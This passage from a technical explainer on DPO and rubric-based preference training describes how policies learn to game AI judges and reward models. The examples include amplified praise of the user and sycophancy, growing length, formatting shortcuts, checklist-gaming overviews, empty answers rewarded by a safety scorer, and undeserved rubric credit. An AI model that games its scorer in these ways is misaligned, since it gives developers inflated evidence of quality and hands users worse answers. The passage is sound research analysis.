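The evidence for DPO-PRO is mixed. Kim and colleagues trained a model with about three billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, with different amounts of noise in the preferences. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with the data set's chosen ones. With no added noise, plain DPO won 43.8% of comparisons and the three versions of DPO-PRO won 40.3 to 43.2%. When the noise reversed preferences with a probability of 0.3, plain DPO still led, with 36.2% against 33.3 to 35.2%. DPO-PRO led only at a probability of 0.6, with 28.0 to 29.0% against 27.0%. No developer should accept that much noise, because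 the labels then favour the worse answer more often than the better one.

A second test is closer to rubric-scored training. The model wrote formulas for deciding which mothers should receive a limited number of calls from an Indian health programme, and an AI judge compared each pair of formulas ten times to produce a soft label. With no added noise, DPO-PRO's formulas scored 1 to 6% higher than plain DPO's when measured against formulas that people had designed. When GPT-4o-mini compared the formulas, two versions of DPO-PRO came out ahead of plain DPO and two came out behind.

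Soft labels, like averaged scores, don't correct a judge's consistent bias. If a judge always overrates confident answers, q will be near 1 however many times the developer queries the judge.

### Choosing the settings

Most published runs start from a β of about 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default in 2023, but tried four values from 0.05 to 5 when training a model to write positive film reviews. They used 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, and Liu and colleagues later chose the same value for LLM-jp-4. A value that suits one data set may not suit another, partly because answers differ in length. A gap of 5 requires a large change in the probability of a one-word answer, but an average change of only about 1% in the probability of each word in a 500-word answer. Developers with enough resources therefore test several values. Shi and colleagues tested six, and Rafailov and colleagues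 tested seven in 2024.

The **learning rate** sets the size of each adjustment, and the **batch size** is the number of pairs used to compute it. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs and raised the learning rate gradually to 0.000001 over the first 150 adjustments. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used batches of 1,024 pairs and a learning rate that started at 0.000003 and ended at 0.000002. Shi and colleagues used batches of 32 pairs and peak learning rates of 0.000005 or 0.00001.

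These figures are hard to compare on their own because the number of adjustments differs so much. A single pass through the 62,600 pairs that Shi and colleagues took from UltraFeedback makes almost 2,000 adjustments. The checklist project made two passes through roughly 52,000 pairs, but its batches were so large that it made only about 100 adjustments. A developer who copies a learning rate should therefore also copy the batch size and the number of passes.

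One or two passes through the training data are typical, but even one may be too many. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, policies with a small β often gave their best results a quarter of the way through the first pass. Saving copies of the policy during training and testing each one is therefore worthwhile, because the final copy may not be the best.

### What the training curves can show

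Training software usually plots the loss and the **implicit-reward accuracy**, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher log-ratio. Both show whether the policy is learning to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, but neither is a good guide to quality. A loss that stays at 0.693 is a sign that something is broken. Rafailov and colleagues compared both measures with GPT-4's judgements of the policies' summaries and found little or no relationship for DPO. They found a weak relationship for IPO, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries; it vanished among models of the same size.

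The loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, so +2 and −3 give the same loss as −5 and −10. Plotting the two log-ratios separately is therefore more informative. If both fall steeply, it is worth reading some of the policy's new answers to see what has become more likely instead.

Shi and colleagues suggest two further warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next words at each point in an answer. The first is their **entropy**, which is high when the ten have similar probabilities and low when one dominates. In DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, often turning at about the time quality peaked. The second is the total probability of the ten words. If it shrinks, the policy is choosing unlikely words more often, and its answers may become confused or switch language. Neither measure needs a judge, so a developer can track both with little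 computation and stop training when entropy starts to fall or the total probability shrinks.

A developer can also set some pairs aside and calculate the loss on them. If that loss rises while the loss on the training pairs falls, the policy is memorising individual pairs. But the same scorer labelled both sets, so both losses can fall while the policy learns the scorer's mistakes.

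## How a fixed set of pairs can teach a model to game the scorer

In DPO, the policy can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes even though scoring ends before training starts, because the preference labels contain those mistakes. If the scorer favours a feature unrelated to quality, answers with that feature win more pairs than their quality justifies. Training then makes the feature more common in the policy's answers, sometimes far more common than in the training data.

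### How a small bias grows

Suppose a judge slightly favours answers that open by praising the user's question. When two answers are equally good and only one opens with praise, the judge picks that one 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% win rate means that praise adds log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, to an answer's reward.

The best policy for DPO's goal multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the bonus therefore multiplies the odds of an answer with praise by:

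exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 7.4

If 10% of the reference model's answers open with praise, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of 0.82, which is a probability of 45%. The table shows the same calculation for other biases and other values of β, always starting from 10%:

| How often the judge picks the answer with praise | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 12% | 20% | 36% |
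| 55% | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 20% | 86% | over 99% |

The training pairs would barely show the bias. If both answers in each pair come from the reference model, only one of them opens with praise in 18% of pairs, and that answer wins 55% of the time. As a result, 10.9% of chosen answers and 9.1% of rejected ones open with praise. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how often a single feature predicts the label:

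accuracy = ½ + ½ × (difference between the feature's rates in chosen and rejected answers)

Here that is 50.9%, almost the same as guessing. In a set of 20,000 pairs, the response with praise would still be preferred in about 1,980 of the 3,600 pairs where praise could make a difference, clearly more than the 1,800 expected by chance. A developer could find the bias by counting, but only after thinking to check for praise.

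The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that there are enough pairs to estimate the size of the bonus accurately, and that praise is unrelated to quality and to anything else the judge rewards. Real training stops before the optimum, so the habit may spread less. It could also spread more, because many judges are more consistent than this one. If praise won every pair that was otherwise equal, the bonus would have no upper limit. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) likewise treats an AI judge's labels as draws from preferences that may differ from people's.

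Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Their subject is sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the formula applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks:

change in the feature's rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

In this formula, p is the feature's rate before training. The averages of exp(reward / β) are m₁ for answers with the feature, m₀ for answers without it and Z for all answers. In the praise example, m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.64, so the rate rises 35 percentage points, from 10% to 45%. If p is zero, the rate stays at zero, so in this ideal case training can amplify an existing habit but not create a new one.

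The formula also shows that a few badly overrated answers can reinforce bad behaviour even when the judge scores better answers higher on average. Suppose every answer that corrects the user gets a reward of 0.1. Of the answers that agree with the user, 95% get 0 and 5% get 0.5, because the judge rates them as unusually persuasive. The average reward is then 0.1 for corrections and 0.025 for agreement. If 10% of answers agreed with the user before training, the best policy agrees 9% of the time at β = 0.5 but 25% of the time at β = 0.1, because a smaller β gives the highest rewards more influence.

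Shapira and colleagues also measured rewards across several models and data sets. On a substantial share of prompts, agreement received a higher reward than correction, and the size of this gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Their analysis concerns human labels and a separate reward model, but DPO is designed to reach the same ideal policy.

### Going past the training answers

For a feature that comes in degrees, the policy can go beyond the whole range of the training data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows this with the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 on average. The experimenters then trained copies of it in different ways:

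| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |

No training answer in the last row had more than three sections, yet the policy learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the answers it sees, whereas DPO trains it on the difference between two answers, and "more sections" has no natural stopping point. The experiment is an extreme case because the preferred answer in every pair had more sections. A judge with a mild bias towards headings would sometimes choose the answer with fewer, and those labels would limit how many sections the policy learned to add.

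Curci and colleagues studied a less artificial case. They kept the prompts from a preference data set in which several models had written the answers and an AI judge had ranked them, but replaced each pair of answers with one from a larger model and one from a smaller model of the same family. They always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. For one of the policies they trained, OLMo 2 1B after supervised fine-tuning, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The new data lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs of models.

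The training curves made the single pairs of models look better than they were, with implicit-reward accuracy about 27 points higher. The policies had found an easy way to tell the answers apart, which did little to improve their own answers.

Formatting was one such shortcut. Curci and colleagues gave a simple classifier only 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, from answers to school maths problems. They reported its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly selected chosen answer above a randomly selected rejected one. It was 83% for two OLMo 2 models whose answers were similar in length, and 100% for another pair of models.

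A shortcut of this kind may not show up in counts over a whole data set. Suppose the chosen answers use hash marks more often than the rejected ones on maths prompts, but less often on coding prompts. The two differences could cancel out in the total, but the policy could still learn both. Counting separately for each type of prompt would reveal them.

When the answers came from nine models instead of a single pair, still without a judge, average results improved for three of four policies. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the experiment did not change the formatting alone. It also fits poorly with the earlier finding in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that answers from one pair of small models could match Tülu 3's much more expensive data. The two projects used different policies and prompts, and it is not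 yet clear when the shortcut will outweigh the real difference in quality. On-policy pairs avoid this shortcut, so any feature that predicts their labels must do so because of a real difference in quality, the scorer's bias or chance.

### Length

Length is the best-documented example of a small difference that grows in training. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of human preferences, one for conversations and one for summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in the conversations and 8% longer in the summaries. After DPO, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

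Testing the policy on the training pairs would not have revealed its preference for length, because the implicit reward (β times the log-ratio) had little or no correlation with length on those answers. On new answers from the policy, which were much longer on average, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in the implicit reward.

In the conversation experiment, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same time. Further training increased length and KL divergence but did not raise the win rate. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so some of the early gain may have come from length rather than quality.

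Park and colleagues then changed the loss by adding this term to each pair's margin:

α × (length of the chosen answer − length of the rejected answer)

If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 40 tokens (words or parts of words) longer, the term adds 0.4 to the margin. At the start of training, the pair's weight in the update is then 0.40 instead of 0.50. If the chosen answer is 40 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.60, so pairs in which the shorter answer won have more influence. With this term, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and finished higher than with plain DPO, while the answers were little more than half as long and the KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

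*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's loss is sensitive to length, apart from any bias in the labels. This could happen because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its words, so training has more terms to change in a long answer. The paper's modified loss shortened answers by 10 to 40% and improved results. Some developers instead divide each log-ratio by the answer's length. Curci and colleagues did this in all their runs, but training on data from single pairs of models still gave poor results, so correcting for length did not remove the other shortcuts.

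Newer scorers can have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested, and in several recent ones the bias was against long answers. Their developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for verbosity and overcorrected. Some of these models scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A policy trained on their labels could learn to leave out necessary detail.

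Results from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* suggest that the effect also depends on the rubric. The project reports win rates on AlpacaEval both with and without a correction for length. The table gives the change from before training, in percentage points:

| Source of the labels | Change in raw win rate | Change after length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | +11.3 | +5.3 |
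| ArmoRM reward model | +4.1 | +1.9 |
| Checklists | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| Judge rating four general qualities | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Judge giving one overall score | −4.7 | −2.8 |

In the first three rows, the correction removes more than half of the raw gain, which suggests that longer answers produced part of it. The pattern reverses for the judge that rated four general qualities, so the policy trained on its scores may have learned to write shorter answers. However, the differences in the lower rows are only a few points, and win rates are only indirect evidence of length. Counting the words in each policy's answers before and after training would be easy and would show whether they got longer or shorter.

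Controlling length may also leave the policy free to exploit something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO. The answers became shorter as intended, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The experiment did not use DPO, but a fixed set of pairs can also contain several biases, and removing one from the labels leaves the others in place.

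### When further training makes the policy worse

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues studied over-optimisation in DPO by training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third method called SLiC. SLiC's loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is 1 or more, so pairs that the policy already separates by that much don't affect training. They ran each method with seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries with those in the data set.

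For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With the loosest limits on divergence, the decline usually began after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model and began to decline almost at once, while the largest was more resistant to the decline. SLiC's loss stops widening the margin once it reaches a fixed size, but SLiC did no better than DPO, so limiting the margin this way is not enough to prevent the decline.

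A formula from earlier research on reward models fitted the results well:

quality = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, for example, the peak is at d = 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the results show a peak but don't establish this exact formula. A developer also can't use it to decide in advance where to stop, because a and b have to be fitted to policies that someone has already trained and tested.

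GPT-4 judged quality in these experiments, and people had labelled the training pairs, so the judge was at least separate from the source of the labels. If GPT-4 favoured long summaries, its scores probably understated the harm from verbosity, which makes the decline more convincing but the position of the peak less certain. Shi and colleagues measured quality with a reward model in their DPO and IPO runs, where the largest gaps between chosen and rejected answers often went with worse results after about 1,000 adjustments.

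Length explains only part of the decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added the length term to the loss, the policies still peaked and then got worse. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when β kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest features that predict the labels.

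Another cause is that the loss does not directly control answers outside the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers that are equally likely before training. The data contain two pairs, and the first answer beats the second in one and loses to it in the other. The loss is lowest when these two answers have equal probabilities, however small. A policy that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has scored, therefore has the same loss as one that splits its output evenly between the first two.

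They also trained a small network on a single preference between two short sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. The ideal policy in the praise example cannot produce a kind of answer that the reference model never produces, but real training can make a very rare kind of answer common without any label in its favour.

The KL penalty in DPO's goal ought to limit this kind of drift. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why its effect weakens. When the margin m is small, the DPO loss is approximately:

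loss = 0.693 − m/2 + m²/8

For the earlier pair with a margin of 0.5, this gives 0.474, which matches the exact loss to three decimal places. As the margin widens, the second term lowers the loss and the third raises it. If the answers come from the current policy, the third term acts like a KL penalty. On-policy pairs meet this condition at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same. As the policy changes, the fixed pairs no longer represent its answers. The third term then tends to lower the probability of both answers in a pair, which moves probability to answers outside the data.

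Nguyen and colleagues checked this in a toy problem with four possible answers. With a large β, the third term pulled the policy in nearly the same direction as a true KL penalty. With a small β, the two directions diverged and could even be opposed. DPO's constraint on the policy can therefore fail when it is most needed, after the policy has moved far from the reference model.

### Overviews instead of answers

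When the labels come from a rubric, gaming can look like the overviews that the policy sometimes wrote in early runs of the checklist project. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* treats these overviews as a sign of reward hacking and notes that an earlier project had a similar problem.

An overview can score well on a checklist because many questions ask whether a text covers something. One of the project's prompts asks how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects the command of fire-service incidents. An answer earns marks for explaining the effect, flowing logically, covering several effects, leaving out irrelevant information and being concise. A short outline of the effects to be discussed could earn most of those marks from a lenient judge while explaining very little. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness in judges that gave credit for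 points an answer did not state.

As a remedy, the project added one criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and its tone must suit the context.

The weights of the five dyspraxia questions add up to 420. Suppose an overview scores 90 on each of them and a real answer scores 85, because it contains more detail for the judge to fault. Suppose also that the overview scores 10 on the added criterion and the real answer scores 90:

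| | Overview | Real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original five questions | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| With the added criterion | 74.6 | 86.0 |

The added criterion reverses the label, but it would have less effect on a longer checklist. With 15 questions of the same average weight, the scores would be 84.1 and 85.4, and a small error by the judge could give the overview the higher score again. A hard rule, where an answer cannot make up for a violation with other merits, would not weaken as the checklist grew.

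The added criterion also combines directness and tone, although the project wanted each question to cover one aspect of an answer. Judges often give credit when an answer meets only part of a combined requirement, so an overview in a suitable tone might still earn a fair score. Two separate criteria would be easier to check. The final policies improved on all five benchmarks, so the added criterion was compatible with good results, but this does not show how much it contributed, because the account of the overviews comes from early experiments, not a controlled comparison.

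The case also shows the limits of a rubric written for each prompt. None of the original questions was wrong, but an overview could satisfy them without doing what the user had asked. The researchers noticed the problem in the policy's answers rather than in its scores.

### Labels that are wrong by chance

A fixed set of pairs can also mislead a policy when the judge has no consistent bias. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two ways this can happen when the data contain few examples of some kinds of answer:

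- **Type I reward hacking:** a poor kind of answer wins by chance, and the policy learns to produce it.
- **Type II reward hacking:** a good kind of answer loses by chance, and the policy stops producing it.

Because preferences are partly random, a fixed set of pairs can favour some poor answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose true reward is 1 lower than its rival's still wins 27% of the time. Suppose a data set includes 1,000 rare kinds of poor answer, each in a single pair against an answer whose true reward is 1 higher. About 270 of them will be labelled as the better answer. If each kind appeared in 25 such pairs instead, only about seven kinds would win most of their pairs.

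Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO, IPO and several related methods are susceptible to both types of error. Their first problem has three possible answers with true rewards between 0 and 1, and the best answer is well represented in the data. Even so, the trained policy's average reward has about a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. In their second problem, the reference model is already the best policy, and training has about a 10% chance of lowering its average reward by more than 0.1. For DPO, no value of β removes either risk.

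Staying close to the reference model does not solve the problem, because KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of how many pairs support the move. If the reference model often writes a certain kind of answer that appears in only one pair, one wrong label can change the policy's behaviour considerably while adding little KL divergence. On-policy pairs make this mismatch less likely, since the answers the policy writes most often are also the most common in the data.

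These results cover worst cases in very small problems, so they show that the errors can happen but not how often. Rashidinejad and Tian also designed a training method that reduces the influence of poorly supported labels. Models trained with it scored up to 13 points higher on AlpacaEval than models trained with DPO, but the method changes several things at once, and an AI judge decided the wins.

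More pairs reduce chance errors but not a consistent bias. A judge that favours praise in 55% of pairs will still do so in a data set ten times as large, and the policy will learn that bias more accurately.

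## Gaming when the scorer grades the model's new answers

A policy trained on a fixed set of pairs learns the scorer's mistakes on the answers in those pairs. If the developer keeps scoring the policy's new answers during training, the policy can also learn mistakes that no earlier answer had triggered.

Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of answer once in a million times, and the judge always overrates it. If the developer samples eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, the chance that any of those 160,000 answers is of this kind is about 15%. But if a first round of training happens to make such answers a thousand times as likely, the next 160,000 will include about 160 of them.

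### DPO in repeated rounds

A developer can repeat the whole DPO procedure by sampling new answers from the trained policy, scoring and pairing them, and training again. This keeps the pairs on-policy. Developers often also use the policy from each round as the reference model for the next, which weakens the limit on how far the policy can move. In the ideal case, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward / β) and then rescales. After k rounds with the same scorer, the probability is proportional to:

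π_ref(y|x) × exp(k × reward / β)

Here π_ref is the original reference model. Three rounds with β = 0.1 therefore lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.033. In the earlier example, the judge picked the answer that opened with praise in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, and one round raised the share of such answers from 10% to 45%. A second round would raise it to 86% and a third to 98%. If the developer kept the original reference model in every round, the share would stay at 45%.

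*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the same model as policy and judge. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one three times against a five-point rubric covering relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the new model as the judge.

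| | Before DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The model became a slightly better judge, so its errors did not simply compound. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later versions. But the win rate does not correct for length, and scores on the two tests with answer keys fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method could lead to reward hacking.

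Other experiments from that year found clearer problems by the third round. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), answers grew to almost three times the length of GPT-4's when the loss had no length penalty, and the length-corrected win rate was 12%, far below the raw figure. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 model trained on an AI judge's labels rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%. Each round used the same prompts, and the paper suggests that new prompts might have reduced the fall.

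In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) saw the gains from self-rewarding fade in models with about seven billion parameters. They suspect that part of the cause is that the judge has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. Its arbitrary choice becomes a training label, and the model trained on that label then judges the next round.

Forced choices may become more common as training goes on. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that an improving policy tends to write answers that all score highly, so the chosen and rejected answers differ less. In the earlier model of scoring errors, the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers differed by 2.0 in quality and 2.0 in error when quality and error varied equally. If the spread in quality halves and the spread in error stays the same, the expected difference in quality falls to 0.6 and the difference in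 error rises to about 2.5, so the policy learns mostly the scorer's error from each pair.

### Newer evidence on drift over rounds

Performance can still peak early when DPO is repeated. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds. After each round, a reward model scored the policy's new answers, and 10% of the resulting labels were deliberately reversed. A different judge, GPT-4.1-nano, compared the answers with those from before DPO. Performance peaked after the second round and fell in the third.

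Their explanation is that a policy trained on wrong labels becomes the next reference model, so later training keeps the policy close to its mistakes. Randomly reversed labels would not teach the policy any particular habit, but the reward model's own biases were also present in every round, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from those of the reversals.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found no consistent sign of gaming over its rounds. Results on school maths and general knowledge changed little, and those on a test of truthfulness did not fall systematically. These results make a general collapse unlikely, but they would not reveal a habit such as needless length or flattery. The policy did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt when the researchers updated the reference model but reused the old pairs instead of collecting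 fresh answers.

Fresh labels from a trusted source can correct some of the drift. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with PPO, an older form of online reinforcement learning. In each of four rounds, a seven-billion-parameter model compared the policy's new answers in place of human labellers. A much smaller reward model learned from those labels and then scored the policy during training. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but had not disappeared after four, and most of the gains came in the first three.

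The small reward model worked best when trained on the labels from all rounds. Restarting each round from the supervised model was more reliable than continuing from the latest policy, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A rubric scorer with a fixed judge and fixed instructions gets no such correction, so it will make the same mistakes in every round.

Correcting a bias can also slow real improvement. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers retrained the reward model over five rounds on a growing set of preferences. In each of the first three rounds, training rapidly drove the share of biased answers towards 100%. The bias grew more slowly in the fourth round and much more slowly in the fifth, because fewer pairs had a biased chosen answer and an unbiased rejected one. But the win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth round, because bias and answer quality were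 strongly correlated.

### DPO with scoring during training

A developer can shorten the rounds until scoring runs alongside training. In online DPO, the policy writes new answers every few updates and the judge labels new pairs from them. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Random Is Hard to Beat* with judges of very different quality, keeping the reference model frozen throughout. The judge that labelled the pairs also measured the win rate against the starting model, and seven benchmarks with answer keys were used for comparison.

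The table gives results for prompts about harmlessness, with randomly selected pairs. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the changes in benchmark accuracy are in percentage points:

| Judge | Llama 3.2 3B: win rate | Llama 3.2 3B: benchmarks | Qwen3 1.7B: win rate | Qwen3 1.7B: benchmarks | Gemma 2B: win rate | Gemma 2B: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 73.7% | −11.5 | 97.9% | −5.3 | 78.9% | −12.4 |
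| Skywork, a strong reward model | 77.1% | +0.2 | 60.9% | +1.2 | 73.6% | +0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini with written criteria | 85.5% | +0.1 | 85.1% | +0.5 | 68.5% | +0.3 |

The highest win rate, 97.9%, coincided with a clear loss of ability. Results for Llama and Gemma under the weak judge also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. A policy might collapse in one run and lose little in another. After a collapse, Llama's replies were unrelated to the question.

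The most extreme case used Beaver, a reward model for safety. Gemma's answers averaged 206 characters before training and 59 after 200 updates. After 500 updates, all 16 sampled answers were empty, even though training used a frozen reference model. The judge still preferred the trained model to the starting model more than 70% of the time. An empty answer can't contain anything harmful, which may be why it scored well.

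Training with the stronger judges caused almost no loss on the benchmarks. But the win rates in the table come from the same judges that trained the policies, so they can't show how much of the gain was real. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and a policy could keep both while learning to write in a way that its judge overrates.

### How much new credit is undeserved

The best measurements of how models game rubrics come from online reinforcement learning, not DPO. Unlike DPO, GRPO uses the size of each score as well as the order. The rates below therefore do not predict how often a DPO policy would game its scorer, but they show what a policy can learn from a rubric and a judge that keeps grading its new answers.

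Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they ran training once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, which had made far fewer false positives in their tests before training. Every 25 steps, they examined the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and asked which criteria it had just begun to pass. They then calculated an **exploitation rate**:

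exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly passed criteria)

The panel is the same three leading models that supplied the trusted verdicts in the tests before training. If the training judge newly passes three criteria with weights of 10, 6 and 4, and all three panel members reject only the one with a weight of 4, the exploitation rate is 4/20, or 20%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as exploited, which makes the measure conservative.

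| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved by the end in both fields. But the rate of undeserved credit also rises when real improvement slows, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean the policy was finding more of the judge's errors. For example, if the policy gained 61 points of deserved credit and 39 of undeserved credit in one period, then 21 and 39 in a later one, the rate would rise from 39% to 65% even though the policy gained the same amount of undeserved credit in both.

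Other results strengthen the case for gaming. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept nearly all of its gain. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also exploited the weak judge. Their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

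The wrongly credited answers followed the three patterns described earlier: partly met requirements, unstated content and loose matches. The most common fault, in 32.9% of cases, was supplying only one of two things that a criterion required. In another 21.1%, the answer was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. These proportions barely changed during training, so the policy mostly produced more of the same errors rather than new kinds. A developer who finds these faults in early answers therefore knows roughly what to look for later.

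### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also raise its score without fooling the judge. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged without it.

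In the comparison without the rubric, each panel member rated both answers on a scale from 1 to 7 for several general qualities. The trained policy's average changes were:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% was on whether statements were true or the answer avoided something undesirable. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

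Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should mention, but listing every way it could mislead or waste the reader's time is much harder. A policy that adds more facts will usually meet more criteria. It may lose nothing for the errors it adds with them, because a rubric seldom contains a criterion against an error its writer did not foresee.

In the comparison without the rubric, the panel was instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to consider conciseness as a separate quality, so long answers had less of an advantage than under the rubric. This could explain part of the disagreement. No doctors compared the answers directly. HealthBench results improved in the same run, but about three quarters of that test's weight is also on content that should be present. Whether the trained policy was worse overall depends on how much a reader values completeness over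 accuracy and brevity, though the fall in factual correctness is harder to excuse in medical advice.

The preference for the untrained model appeared in all four runs, though overall quality fell less with the better judge, gpt-oss-120b. On the medical prompts, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. On the science prompts, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. These averages come from a separate comparison of all four runs, so the medical figure differs slightly from the one in the table.

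The same imbalance could affect DPO. If a rubric rewards an answer mainly for what it contains, the longer answer in a pair will often win, even when the judge and the rubric writer both follow the developer's instructions.

### When the reference measure fails too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference measure. They had it score a large set of answers from 0 to 9 and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. The Qwen3 models judged three policies during GRPO, and gpt-oss-120b then graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts. If the training judge's scores rose while gpt-oss-120b's fell, the policy was exploiting errors that only the smaller judge made.

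This happened with every judge that scored without reasoning first. These judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from them. A larger judge delayed the gaming and let quality peak higher. A KL penalty did not prevent the later decline.

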